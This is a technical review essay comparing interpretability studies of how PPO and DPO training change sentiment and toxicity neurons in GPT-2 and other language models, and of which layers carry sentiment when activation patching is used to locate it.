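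Reinforcement learning also usually leaves most weights almost unchanged, whatever the training is meant to achieve. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training with seven methods, including PPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of individual weights were effectively unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after ordinary fine-tuning on example texts. In the two cases they examined by layer, the changes were spread fairly evenly through the model.

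Part of this apparent stability comes from rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) tracked a 30-billion-parameter model during similar training and found that more than 99% of its weights changed at each update when stored with 32 bits per number. In one run, only about 0.6% still differed after rounding to 16 bits. Nearly all the weights in such models change, but by tiny amounts. The small changes in GPT-2's weights therefore don't show that PPO treated negative sentiment specially. Anand and Getzen say they expected small changes because PPO limits each update.

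The activations are a better test of the wrapper idea. If PPO works by suppressing the negative neurons, they should activate less after training. Anand and Getzen measured the activations of the neurons with the ten most negative value vectors, using prompts that had led the original model to write negative text. The activations did not fall consistently, and some of the ten neurons became more active.

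The mean sentiment score nearly tripled while some of the neurons grew more active, so a fall in those neurons' activity cannot explain the improvement. This measurement of activations, rather than weights, is the study's clearest evidence against giving all ten neurons a large role. Anand and Getzen suggest that the increased activity may reflect some randomness in which neurons they selected. Another possibility is that these neurons contribute little to negative reviews in normal use, and PPO achieved its effect elsewhere in the model.

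Anand and Getzen also ran PPO while allowing only two or four layers to change, which could have tested the layer claim more directly. They report that the weights moved slightly more in these runs, with most cosines still well above 0.9995. They don't report which layers they trained or how positive the resulting models became. Much better results from training layers 6 to 9 than from training other groups of four layers would have strengthened the layer claim, though training can also suppress a concept in layers that did not produce it.

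### Raising the neurons' activity

In the study's only causal test of the located neurons, raising their activity in the PPO-trained model lowered its mean sentiment score from 0.80 to 0.43. This reversed about 70% of PPO's gain over the original model, which had scored 0.27.

The test had no control with random neurons, so it cannot show that the effect depended on choosing negative ones. Any strong disturbance might have moved the score away from 0.80. Geva and colleagues included such a control in their experiment on toxic language, and random neurons had a much smaller effect than the chosen ones. The same could be true here, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

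More recent work on sentiment shows why the control matters. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed a direction from negative to positive emotion in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added it to the residual stream, and subtracted it, while the model classified tweets. They measured the effect on the log probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", and repeated the test with 50 random directions of the same length:

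| Direction, at 5% of the stream's length | Shift towards "positive" or "negative" |
|---|---|
| Emotion direction | 0.28 |
| Emotion direction, with patterns common in neutral text removed | 1.21 |
| Random directions, median | 0.14 |
| Random directions, largest | 0.59 |

The plain emotion direction produced a shift of 0.28, but at least one random direction produced a shift twice as large. Without the random directions as a control, the 0.28 would have looked like evidence that the model uses the emotion direction for sentiment. The cleaned-up direction had a clearly larger effect than all 50 random directions.

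The control must also disturb the model about as much. Khan and colleagues removed the whole space spanned by their emotion directions, and accuracy on the tweets fell by 9.7 percentage points. Removing random spaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by only 0.5 points. However, removing the emotion space also changed the activations far more, by 8.1% of their squared length compared with 0.35%. When the researchers matched the size of the change, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points more than removing a random one. A fair control for Anand and Getzen's test would therefore use random neurons from the same layers and raise their activity until they changed the residual stream as much as the negative neurons did.

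Anand and Getzen also did not report whether the text remained fluent. A sentiment classifier scores even nonsense between 0 and 1. If it tends to score nonsense near the middle, a loss of fluency alone could bring the average close to 0.43. Lee and colleagues guarded against this in their toxicity tests by also reporting perplexity and how well the output matched real Wikipedia text.

In a separate experiment, Anand and Getzen added a reward for moving ten negative value vectors away from their original values, hoping to remove the negative concepts permanently. The model stopped producing normal language when the reward was large, and the vectors changed too little to matter when it was small. They found no stable setting in between. The reward increased with distance in any direction, so it may have damaged whatever else those neurons do.

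After PPO, GPT-2 still contained value vectors that promote words such as "worthless" and "horrendous", and increasing the activations of the located neurons together made its output less positive. This is evidence that the training had not made the model's positive behaviour robust to changes in its activations. The intervention doesn't show how much each neuron contributed, or that neurons in other layers would have had less effect.

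Raising activity also doesn't show whether GPT-2 normally relies on these neurons to write negative text. Testing that would require weakening them in the original model and checking whether its reviews became more positive. The paper's discussion mentions that subtracting the negative vectors can suppress negative output but reports no such experiment.

The project page lists activation patching among its methods and defines it loosely as modifying activations to test causal effects, but the reported test did not copy any activations between runs. Anand and Getzen could have patched between their two versions of the model by copying the ten neurons' activations from the original model into the trained one on the same text. This would have used only values that the original model produces, and it would have measured how much of the difference between the two models passes through those neurons.

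## How much of a behaviour do such neurons explain when they are patched?

Researchers have tested toxicity neurons by copying their activations between two versions of a model, a test that is missing for sentiment neurons. An early study concluded that training makes a model less toxic by teaching it to bypass a small set of toxic neurons. A later study patched those neurons in four models and found that they accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity.

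### The earlier view: training bypasses the toxic neurons

After Lee and colleagues had found the 128 value vectors closest to their toxicity probe, they trained GPT-2 medium to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method learns from pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_+)}{p_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{p(y_-)}{p_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

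Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, *p* with subscript 0 is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and *β* is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable and the rejected text less probable, both relative to the frozen copy. Both texts in each pair continued the same Wikipedia sentence. GPT-2 wrote the preferred text normally, and wrote the rejected text while an algorithm pushed the model along the toxicity probe's direction.

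On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770, one of the 128 toxic neurons, lowered the score from 0.453 to 0.305, about 60% of DPO's reduction. DPO reduced the toxic neurons' average activation but hardly changed the model's weights. Every set of parameters, including the toxic neurons' key and value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

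Lee and colleagues traced this fall to a shift in the residual stream. At layer 19, where neuron 770 is, training had shifted the stream by a similar vector across prompts, moving it out of the region where the neuron activates. The shift came from small changes in many earlier value vectors. Strangely, most of these had moved in the opposite direction to the shift.

This happens because an inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activation. If the activation is −0.1 and training changes the value vector by *δ*, the neuron's contribution to the stream changes by −0.1*δ*. So if *δ* points away from the shift, it pushes the stream along the shift. Each push is tiny, but they can add up across GPT-2 medium's almost 100,000 neurons.

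Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons without removing the model's ability to write toxic text. Their measurements support the claim that the neurons survive training and activate less afterwards, but don't show how much of the drop in toxicity this reduced activation causes. Their subtraction experiment doesn't show it either, because they set the strength of the subtraction to match the trained model's perplexity.

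### Patching the toxic neurons in four models

To measure this share directly, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO. They recorded each neuron's average activation over the same 1,199 prompts, generating 20 tokens per prompt. They then held the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model at their post-DPO averages and generated text again.

In GPT-2 medium, the toxicity score was 0.545 for the original model, 0.465 with the patch and 0.210 after DPO. The toxic neurons' share of the reduction is therefore:

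$$\frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} = \frac{0.080}{0.335} \approx 24\%$$

The table also gives the result for the smaller sets chosen by their word lists.

| Model | Original score | Top 256 patched | After DPO | Share from top 256 | Neurons with toxic word lists | Share from those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 59 | 19.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 7 | 2.0% |
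| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 3 | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 14 | 0.6% |

These are large effects for so few neurons. The 256 neurons make up 0.26% of those in GPT-2 medium and about 0.06% of those in Mistral. But they account for at most a quarter of the reduction in every model.

Word lists were a much better guide to which neurons mattered in GPT-2 than in Mistral. In GPT-2, patching the 59 neurons with toxic lists produced most of the effect of patching all 256. In Mistral, patching the 14 neurons with toxic lists had almost no effect, so nearly all of the larger set's effect depended on neurons whose lists don't look toxic.

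### How far to trust the shares

Lee and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, an online service, while Yang and colleagues used Detoxify, an open model. The original GPT-2 medium scored 0.453 with Perspective API and 0.545 with Detoxify on the same set of prompts, so raw scores can't be compared across the two studies. The percentages in the table are safer to compare because each is based on scores from a single classifier.

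The use of average activations is a bigger concern, because the patch gives each neuron one fixed value for all texts. This moves the neuron to its new average and stops it from varying. A neuron that normally activates strongly just before an insult could no longer do so, even if DPO had left its average unchanged. Fixing the same neurons at their original averages would separate the two effects, but the published tables don't include either this control or one with 256 random neurons. If fixing the activations lowers toxicity by itself, 24% is probably an overestimate.

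Yang and colleagues also patched in only one direction, from the trained model into the original. Patching the other way could give a different share if several neurons can have the same effect. There is a smaller uncertainty about Mistral, whose score after DPO is 0.191 in the main results and 0.221 in the appendix. Using the higher figure would raise the top 256 neurons' share from 16.5% to 18%.

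### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's push along the probe's direction *w* changed:

$$\Delta_i = (a_i v_i - a_i' v_i') \cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here *a* and *v* are the neuron's average activation and value vector before DPO, and the marked versions are the same quantities after DPO. A positive result means the neuron adds less toxicity than before. The result was positive for 52 to 58% of the neurons, depending on the model, and the rest moved towards toxicity, so DPO's net effect is a small difference between two large, opposing sums.

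Yang and colleagues divided the neurons with a positive result into four groups, by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the original activation:

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | GPT-2 medium | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
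| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |

The earlier explanation covered only the first row. Neurons in the second row add toxicity because their activation is negative and their value vector has a negative dot product with the probe's direction, so the product of the two is positive. If the dot product is −1, raising the activation from −0.10 to −0.08 cuts the toxicity the neuron adds from 0.10 to 0.08.

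Neurons whose value vectors point away from toxicity can have a clear theme when the vector's sign is reversed. Neuron 301 in layer 15 of GPT-2 medium ranks fourth among these neurons, and its reversed value vector promotes "harmful", "worse", "unfavorable" and "disturbing". These words are closer to negative sentiment than to toxicity.

The researchers then patched the groups into the original model, adding one group at a time. Their toxicity scores imply these shares of DPO's reduction:

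| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Also away from toxicity, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Also towards toxicity, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Patching all four groups together reduces toxicity less than DPO does in Llama, where the toxicity score was 0.278 compared with 0.241 for DPO, and slightly less in Gemma, at 0.260 compared with 0.245. It reduces toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral. Yang and colleagues think this larger reduction occurs because the patch leaves out the neurons that DPO moved towards toxicity. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in all four models, but in GPT-2 it also raised perplexity from about 22 to over 400, so the text was probably close to nonsense.

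In GPT-2, the second group raised the share from 41% to 98%, although GELU keeps each of its negative activations close to zero. Each activation matters little on its own, but the group has about 29,000 neurons. In Mistral, the first group of about 71,000 neurons explained only 2%, while the top 256 explained 16.5%. The top 256 can include neurons with negative activations, and their effect may come from those. The neurons' effects also may not simply add up.

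### What the four groups explain

The direction of each group's change follows from its definition, so the groups are less of a discovery than they appear. DPO barely alters the value vectors, so a neuron can reduce toxicity only through a change in its activation, which must fall if the neuron points towards toxicity and rise if it points away. Across all neurons, Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.004 at most) between the change in a neuron's activation and its alignment with the probe, and they describe the changes as largely random.

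For most neurons, even the label "towards toxicity" may mean little. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with three perpendicular directions, which roughly stood for curses, milder insults and sexual terms. 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of the three and away from another. About 75% of vectors with no connection to toxicity would do the same, just as three coin flips give both heads and tails 75% of the time.

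The patching result shows that many small changes can together have a large causal effect. It doesn't narrow down where toxicity is located, because it involves more than half of all neurons, and the researchers chose these neurons using the outcome of the training they wanted to explain.

A second experiment avoided that circularity by using no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues raised or lowered activations by 1%, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. Making this change to the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe matched or beat DPO in all four models. In GPT-2, for example, the score fell to 0.203.

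The size of the change seems to have mattered surprisingly little. In every model, changing activations by 5% in half of the neurons reduced toxicity less than changing them by 1% in 55% of the neurons. This may be because the edit, like the patch, starts from average activations, so part of its effect comes from holding so many neurons constant. However, perplexity in GPT-2 stayed the same, which would be surprising if the edit had frozen more than half of the model's neurons. The control with original averages would help test this explanation too.

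### Choosing neurons by how much they change

Another way to explain the effect of training is to look for the neurons whose activations changed most, regardless of what they promote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for safety training in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They compared each model before and after DPO on the same generated text and ranked the neurons by how much their activations typically differed.

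They then generated text with the earlier version while copying in the activations of the top 20,000 neurons from the trained one. They copied fresh values at every token, which avoids the problem with averages. A separate model scored how harmful the responses were. By these scores, the patch closed 81% to 102% of the gap between the two versions on one set of prompts, and 71% to 82% on a harder set. Patching random neurons, with the same number taken from each layer, had no effect.

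The top neurons' word lists contained nothing related to safety. Some neurons promoted words about food, and others promoted conjunctions or closing brackets. A search by word list would have missed the neurons that best explained the change.

The comparison with toxicity isn't exact. The 20,000 neurons are 3 to 6% of each model's neurons, and Chen and colleagues note that patching enough neurons will always restore the trained behaviour. Their version of DPO also only rescaled activations in the MLP layers, so the whole effect had to start there. Ordinary DPO can change attention too, so the neurons would explain less of its effect.

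### Promoting a concept and explaining a change

A neuron can strongly promote a concept when it activates and still explain little of why training changed a model's behaviour. Suppose the toy model's starting vector is (0.2, −0.5), where neither neuron activates, and the logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good" is −0.8. Training then changes only the starting vector, to (0.7, −0.5), which lowers the difference to −2.8. Neuron A's activation is zero before and after training, so patching it between the two versions explains 0% of the change. But forcing A's activation to 1.0 in the trained version reverses the whole change, bringing the difference back to −0.8.

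Real models show a similar gap between what toxic neurons can do and what they normally do. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) found that multiplying the positive activations of toxic neurons by ten made Qwen3-0.6B much more toxic. Zeroing the activations of the 500 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score by only 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.08 in GPT-2 medium.

Duan and colleagues infer that the other neurons can jointly produce the same toxic content. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out attention as a source. Part of the reason may also be that the neurons already had little effect. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues found that most of the 100 neurons most aligned with toxicity had slightly negative average activations both before and after DPO. Setting one of these neurons to zero therefore changes almost nothing on a typical token.

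### What this implies for the sentiment neurons

No one has yet patched the negative-sentiment neurons in GPT-2, and Anand and Getzen did not measure how much of the rise in mean sentiment, from 0.27 to 0.80, came through them. The toxicity results suggest that the share is small and that most of the rise came from slight changes in many other neurons. They are only a rough guide, because the toxicity experiments used a different model and training method, and negative sentiment covers a wider range of words than toxicity.

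If patching the ten most negative neurons from the PPO-trained model into the original gave a mean sentiment of *s*, their share would be:

$$\text{share} = \frac{s - 0.27}{0.80 - 0.27}$$

If the share were 24%, as it was for toxicity in GPT-2 medium, the sentiment score would be about 0.40. The share could even be negative, because some of the ten neurons became more active after PPO. To test the claim about layers 6 to 9, one could patch all the neurons in those layers and compare the result with the results of patching other groups of four layers.

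No published study appears to have measured how much of a behaviour these neurons explain when they are patched. The closest is by Hatua, who copied activations at chosen words between positive and negative sentences, one whole layer at a time, within a single GPT-2 model. That experiment measures how each layer responds to a change in wording, so it can't show what PPO changed or what any one neuron contributed.

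## Which layers carry negative sentiment when patching does the locating?

Patching studies have placed sentiment in almost every part of a language model, ranging from layers 0 to 3 of GPT-2 up to its last two layers. Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate three steps. To end a hostile review with "awful", a model has to detect that an earlier word such as "dull" is negative, carry that information to the position where it predicts the next word, and promote negative words there. These steps happen at different positions and depths, and most experiments measure only one or two of them. Anand and Getzen identified layers 6 to 9 from value vectors alone, so their result concerns only the third step.

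### What training for negative reviews changed

In a tutorial on the blog of EleutherAI, an AI research group, Curt Tigges compared two versions of GPT-2 small. The original wrote film reviews of any kind. The other had been trained with PPO to produce text that a classifier rated as negative. On the prompt "This movie was really", the logit of "bad" minus that of "good" was −0.09 in the original and 2.02 in the trained version.

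The logit lens gave the same readings for both versions until layer 10. In the trained version, the layer 10 MLP contributed by far the most to the logit difference. Tigges then patched activations from the trained version into the original. Each attention layer is made up of heads, which copy information between positions. Some heads in layer 11 had the largest effects of any heads when patched individually. Patching heads 4 and 9 of layer 10 together changed the original's answer from "good" to "bad".

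These results can't show where GPT-2 normally handles negative sentiment, because the training changed only layers 10 and 11. Everything before layer 10 was identical in the two versions, so patching it could have no effect. The flip is also weak evidence, because the original model scored the two words almost equally. A shift of 0.09, about 4% of the gap between the versions, was enough to change its answer. The whole analysis used only one prompt, but it does show that training can make GPT-2 prefer "bad" without changing any weights in layers 6 to 9.

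### Sentiment stored at commas

In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) compared the residual stream at positive and negative adjectives in simple film reviews. They found one direction with positive words at one end and negative words at the other. Several ways of computing the direction gave similar results.

They then patched only the part of the stream that lies along this direction. They did this at a single layer of the open model Pythia-1.4b, for 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews. The patch flipped the model's choice between "Positive" and "Negative" in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Directions from the middle layers transferred best from the simple reviews to the real ones.

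To find out which positions hold the sentiment, the researchers gave the larger Pythia-2.8b short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Each story ended with a phrase such as "Jack feels very". They measured the logit of "excited" minus that of "nervous", then reversed the characters' tastes and patched what the attention heads copied from chosen positions. They held each head's attention pattern fixed so that the model couldn't make up for the patch by attending to other words.

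Patching the phrases about parties lowered the logit difference by 38%. Patching only the commas and full stops lowered it by 37%, and patching every position lowered it by 75%. Punctuation therefore carried about half of the effect, although it has no sentiment of its own. Punctuation also mattered more over longer distances. When the phrases ended in full stops, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

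Real film reviews gave a similar result. On reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Ablating the direction only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of that advantage. Ablating random directions had almost no effect. Nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect therefore seems to pass through commas, which patching only sentiment words or only the last token can miss.

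An earlier version of the paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, traced how sentiment moves through GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "I thought this movie was dreadful, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". Path patching identified nine heads in layers 6 to 11, labelled by layer and number. Heads 7.1 and 7.5 copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie". At the last token, head 8.5 reads mainly from that "movie", heads 10.1 and 10.4 read mainly from the adjective and the verb, and head 9.2 reads from all three. The second "movie" therefore holds sentiment for later heads to read, as the commas do in Pythia.

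### Early layers for words, late layers for context?

Hatua tested GPT-2 small without fine-tuning and measured the effects of patching with a linear probe on the last layer, which classified sentences as positive or negative with 95% accuracy. In the first test, Hatua patched each layer at the one sentiment word that differed between the paired sentences. Layers 0 to 3 had the largest effects, with a peak at layer 0. Their effects varied little with the surrounding sentence, which Hatua takes as evidence that these layers detect the word regardless of its context.

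The second test used 8,000 pairs that varied the context, for instance through negation, sarcasm or intensifiers such as "utterly". Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. Hatua concludes that GPT-2 detects sentiment words in its early layers and processes their meaning in context in its late layers.

However, the choice of position can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model reads "The film was dull and I felt", and only two of its parts matter. A head in layer 7 copies the sentiment of "dull" to the last token, and the MLP in layer 9 uses it to raise the logit of "bored". We patch in the residual stream from a version with "superb" in place of "dull". At the position of the replaced word, the patch has its full effect before layer 7 and none afterwards, while at the last token the reverse is true. One experiment would point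 to early layers and the other to late ones, and neither would single out layer 7 or layer 9.

Hatua does not state which positions the context test patched, but the total effect rose steadily from 829 at layer 0 to 5,537 at layer 11, as one would expect from patching the stream at the last token, whatever property of the text was being studied. Some context pairs simply swapped one word for its opposite, such as "incredible" for "abysmal". The effect of these swaps peaked at layer 11, whereas the same kind of swap peaked at layer 0 in the word test. The difference in peak layer therefore probably comes from how the tests were done, not from the kind of sentiment.

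The reported counts are also hard to reconcile. Seven of the 15 context types are said to peak in layers 0 to 2, yet for 13 of the 15 the top three layers are given as 9, 10 and 11. A type's peak layer must be among its top three, so the counts can't both be right unless they use different measures.

The result for single words is more secure because other evidence supports it. Tigges and colleagues split the adjectives into two clusters using only GPT-2 small's word embeddings, before any layer had run. The clusters correctly sorted all the held-out adjectives and 83% of the verbs. The starting vector for "dreadful" therefore already contains the information that the word is negative, so the model hardly needs to compute it.

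### Negation in the middle layers

Negation is a harder case because the model has to combine "not" with another word. Hatua's context test placed negation at layer 11, but two other studies of GPT-2 small point to earlier layers.

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. They patched each attention layer's output at the last token from the affirmative sentence into the negated one and measured the change in the log probability of a chosen next word. The effect was largest in layers 4 and 5, mainly through heads 5.11 and 4.4.

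The location of the heads is the most useful part of this result. The researchers count it as a success when the chosen word becomes more probable after a negation, which seems backwards, because "Paris" should become less probable after "The capital of France is not". Ablating the top heads also raised the researchers' score on their own sentences but lowered it slightly on an outside benchmark, from 0.762 to 0.755. Their sentences were mostly about facts and abilities, so these heads may have little to do with sentiment.

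Tigges and colleagues tracked the sentiment direction through the layers on 27 short texts with a negated word, such as "You never fail". At first, the residual stream at "fail" points towards the negative end of this direction. Between layers 1 and 10, the sentiment at the negated word flipped in at least 96% of the texts with each of the three methods they used to find the direction. In their main example, it flipped after only a few layers.

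The earlier version of the paper also names some neurons that may contribute. The researchers compared GPT-2's value vectors with the sentiment direction and looked at which texts activate the neurons with the closest matches. Neuron 1605 in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Neuron 671 in layer 5 activates on negative words after contractions such as "didn't", and neuron 1237 in layer 6 activates on "but" after "not bad".

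Unlike Anand and Getzen's neurons, which promote negative words, these seem to revise the sentiment of a word the model has already read. Both kinds write along a sentiment direction, so alignment with such a direction can't show whether a neuron promotes negative words or revises sentiment. The evidence for the revising neurons is a few examples, which the researchers call anecdotal, and they did not ablate the neurons.

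The large late-layer effect in Hatua's test is compatible with the middle layers processing negation. If layers 3 to 6 revise the sentiment of "good" after "not", later layers still have to carry the revised sentiment to the last token. Patching those later layers would then have a large effect even though they did not process the negation. Patching the same pairs of sentences at both positions would test this explanation.

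### Does bad news come before good news?

Most of these experiments contrast a positive text with a negative one. This gives a single score for both, so the experiments can't show whether positive and negative sentiment act at different layers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, solved this with a neutral baseline. One prompt reports being accepted into a PhD programme, another reports being rejected, and the neutral one mentions only an email about the programme. Venkatesh patched the residual stream from the positive and negative prompts into the neutral one.

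The experiment used 100 pairs for each kind of news and three small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. The outcome measure was the average log probability of words such as "congratulations" and "thrilled", minus that of words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". The effect of good news typically peaked at 53 to 66% of the model's depth, and the effect of bad news at 14 to 27%. In GPT-2 small, those ranges would be about layers 6 to 8 and layers 2 to 3. Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" may be easy to detect from the surface of the text, while a warm reply needs more context.

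We have good reason to doubt the early peak for bad news. A patch that carries bad news should lower the score, so its effect should be negative. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum patch effect" but doesn't specify whether this means the largest effect in either direction or the highest value. If it means the highest value, the peak for bad news is the layer where the patch lowered the score least, which would be nearly the opposite of what the paper concludes.

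It is also unclear whether Venkatesh took the peak over all positions as well as all layers. If so, patching the stream at "rejected" in an early layer and patching it at the last token in a late layer could each transfer nearly the whole effect, and a tiny difference between them would decide whether the peak counts as early or late.

The steering experiment gives further reason to doubt that bad news has its main influence in the early layers. Venkatesh took the average difference between news and neutral prompts at the typical peak layer and added it to the stream on 50 unrelated neutral prompts. The good-news direction raised the score on 92 to 100% of prompts. The bad-news direction, taken from the early layers, had a strongly inverted effect in Llama and a weak one in the Qwen models.

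The choice of words also limits the claim, because "okay", "noted" and "fine" are flat replies rather than negative words, so the score measures how warmly the model is about to respond. Venkatesh tried two other lists, with words such as "sadly" and "failed", and the good and bad prompts still moved the score in the expected directions. But Venkatesh checked these lists only on the models' normal output, not on the layers where the patches had their effect.

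### Writing the opposite word

Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, studied the writing step more directly. A typical prompt was "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", which calls for a word such as "bad". They measured the logit of the requested kind of word minus that of the original. For each of three prompt styles, they used 200 word pairs, half going from positive to negative and half the reverse.

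The researchers used the logit lens, rather than patching between runs, to find the layers and heads that matter in GPT-2. They then traced connections between them and changed the strength of two heads. The lens readings for successful and failed prompts began to differ around layer 6. MLP layers, especially 8 and 9, mostly pushed towards the new sentiment, while attention layers mostly pushed towards the old one. The researchers averaged over both directions of change, so this result shows that MLP layers 8 and 9 help to write whichever sentiment the prompt requests, not that they specialise in negative words.

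Head 7.5 is an exception among the attention heads. At the last token, it gives 57% of its attention to the label "Negative" and passes that information to the MLPs in layers 8 and 9. Heads 10.1 and 10.4 work against the change by copying the sentiment of the original word. When the prompt ends in "not" instead, the right answer is the original word "good", and these two heads mostly help.

Nguyen and colleagues tested head 7.5 by multiplying what it copies from the label. They asked GPT-2 to rewrite sentences from real film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The share of rewrites that a classifier judged to have flipped sentiment rose from under 50% to over 90%, while the amount of editing changed by less than 10%. This shows that the head can control the sentiment of the output. But the multipliers went up to 1,024, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the head contributes at its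 normal strength.

Earlier work by Tigges and colleagues also found that head 7.5 carries sentiment forward and that heads 10.1 and 10.4 read it from the original words. Head 10.4 also stood out in the EleutherAI comparison, though only 24 heads could have changed there. The studies used different methods, so their agreement on particular heads is stronger evidence than a match between broad ranges of layers. However, they all used prompts about films, and the same heads may matter less in other texts.

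The roles of MLPs and attention also depend on the model. Nguyen and colleagues found similar heads that preserve the old sentiment in Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B, but attention seemed to contribute more to changing the sentiment in those models than in GPT-2.

### Neurons for single emotions

Of the studies compared here, only Wang and colleagues intervened on individual neurons. They instructed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to reply with one of six emotions to everyday events, such as a manager's response to a report. At the prompt's last token, they zeroed the neurons that added most to each layer's emotion direction.

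The researchers measured how far the residual stream pointed along the emotion directions, summed over all layers. Ablating the top two to four neurons per layer, or 56 to 112 in the whole model, caused most of the drop, and ablating up to 128 per layer made little further difference. The researchers also removed the instruction and added each emotion's typical activity to the top neurons. A few neurons per layer again produced most of the effect, and random neurons produced almost none.

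The method partly guarantees this result. The researchers chose neurons because they write along the emotion directions, and the score measures the residual stream along those same directions, so zeroing the neurons lowers the score even if later layers don't use their output. Random neurons are not a full control for this, because they write little along those directions.

In a stronger test, Wang and colleagues examined the text the model wrote. They combined neurons and heads from every layer into a circuit for each emotion and boosted its activity without giving any instruction. On events they had not used to find the circuits, 99.65% of the replies expressed the intended emotion, according to GPT-4o-mini. Adding emotion directions to the residual stream in layers 11 to 20 succeeded in 91% of cases. The circuits clearly influence the output, but the test doesn't show how much of the effect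 comes from neurons and how much from heads. It also shows little about which layers matter, because the researchers gave every layer a minimum number of components.

The circuits for different emotions shared only about 6% of their neurons but 45% of their attention heads. Anger, sadness, fear and disgust are all negative, so a search for "negative-sentiment neurons" may combine several groups of neurons that do different things. The heads seem more general, which fits the idea that they carry many kinds of emotional information forward.

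When Wang and colleagues repeated their work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the largest model in these experiments, adding emotion directions worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for the four negative emotions. They think safety training probably made the model resist negative emotions. If so, the effect of an intervention depends on how developers trained the model as well as on the layer. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found emotion representations that influence behaviour in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Venkatesh, who cites this work, points out that it did not isolate the layers responsible.

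### The results side by side

| Study | Model | Contrast | What changed | Measure | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | GPT-2 small | Before and after training for negative reviews | Stream, MLPs and heads | "bad" minus "good" | Layers 10 and 11, the only ones trained |
| *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* | GPT-2 small | Positive and negative reviews | Heads | Positive minus negative words | Heads in layers 7 to 10 |
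| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia-2.8b | Loving and hating parties | What heads copy from phrases or punctuation | "excited" minus "nervous" | Split by position, not layer |
| Hatua, word test | GPT-2 small | Positive and negative words | Each layer, at the word | Probe on the last layer | Layers 0 to 3 |
| Hatua, context test | GPT-2 small | Negation, sarcasm and other changes | Each layer, position not stated | Probe on the last layer | Layers 8 to 11 |
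| Al Mofael and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Affirmative and negated sentences | Attention output at the last token | Log probability of the next word | Layers 4 and 5 |
| Venkatesh | Three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters | Good or bad news and a neutral baseline | Stream at each layer | Warm minus flat replies | Bad news at 14–27% of depth, good news at 53–66% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Requested and original sentiment | Strength of heads 7.5 and 10.1 | New minus original word | MLPs 8 and 9, heads in layers 7 to 10 |
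| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Six emotions | Top neurons in every layer | Stream along emotion directions | Layers not compared |

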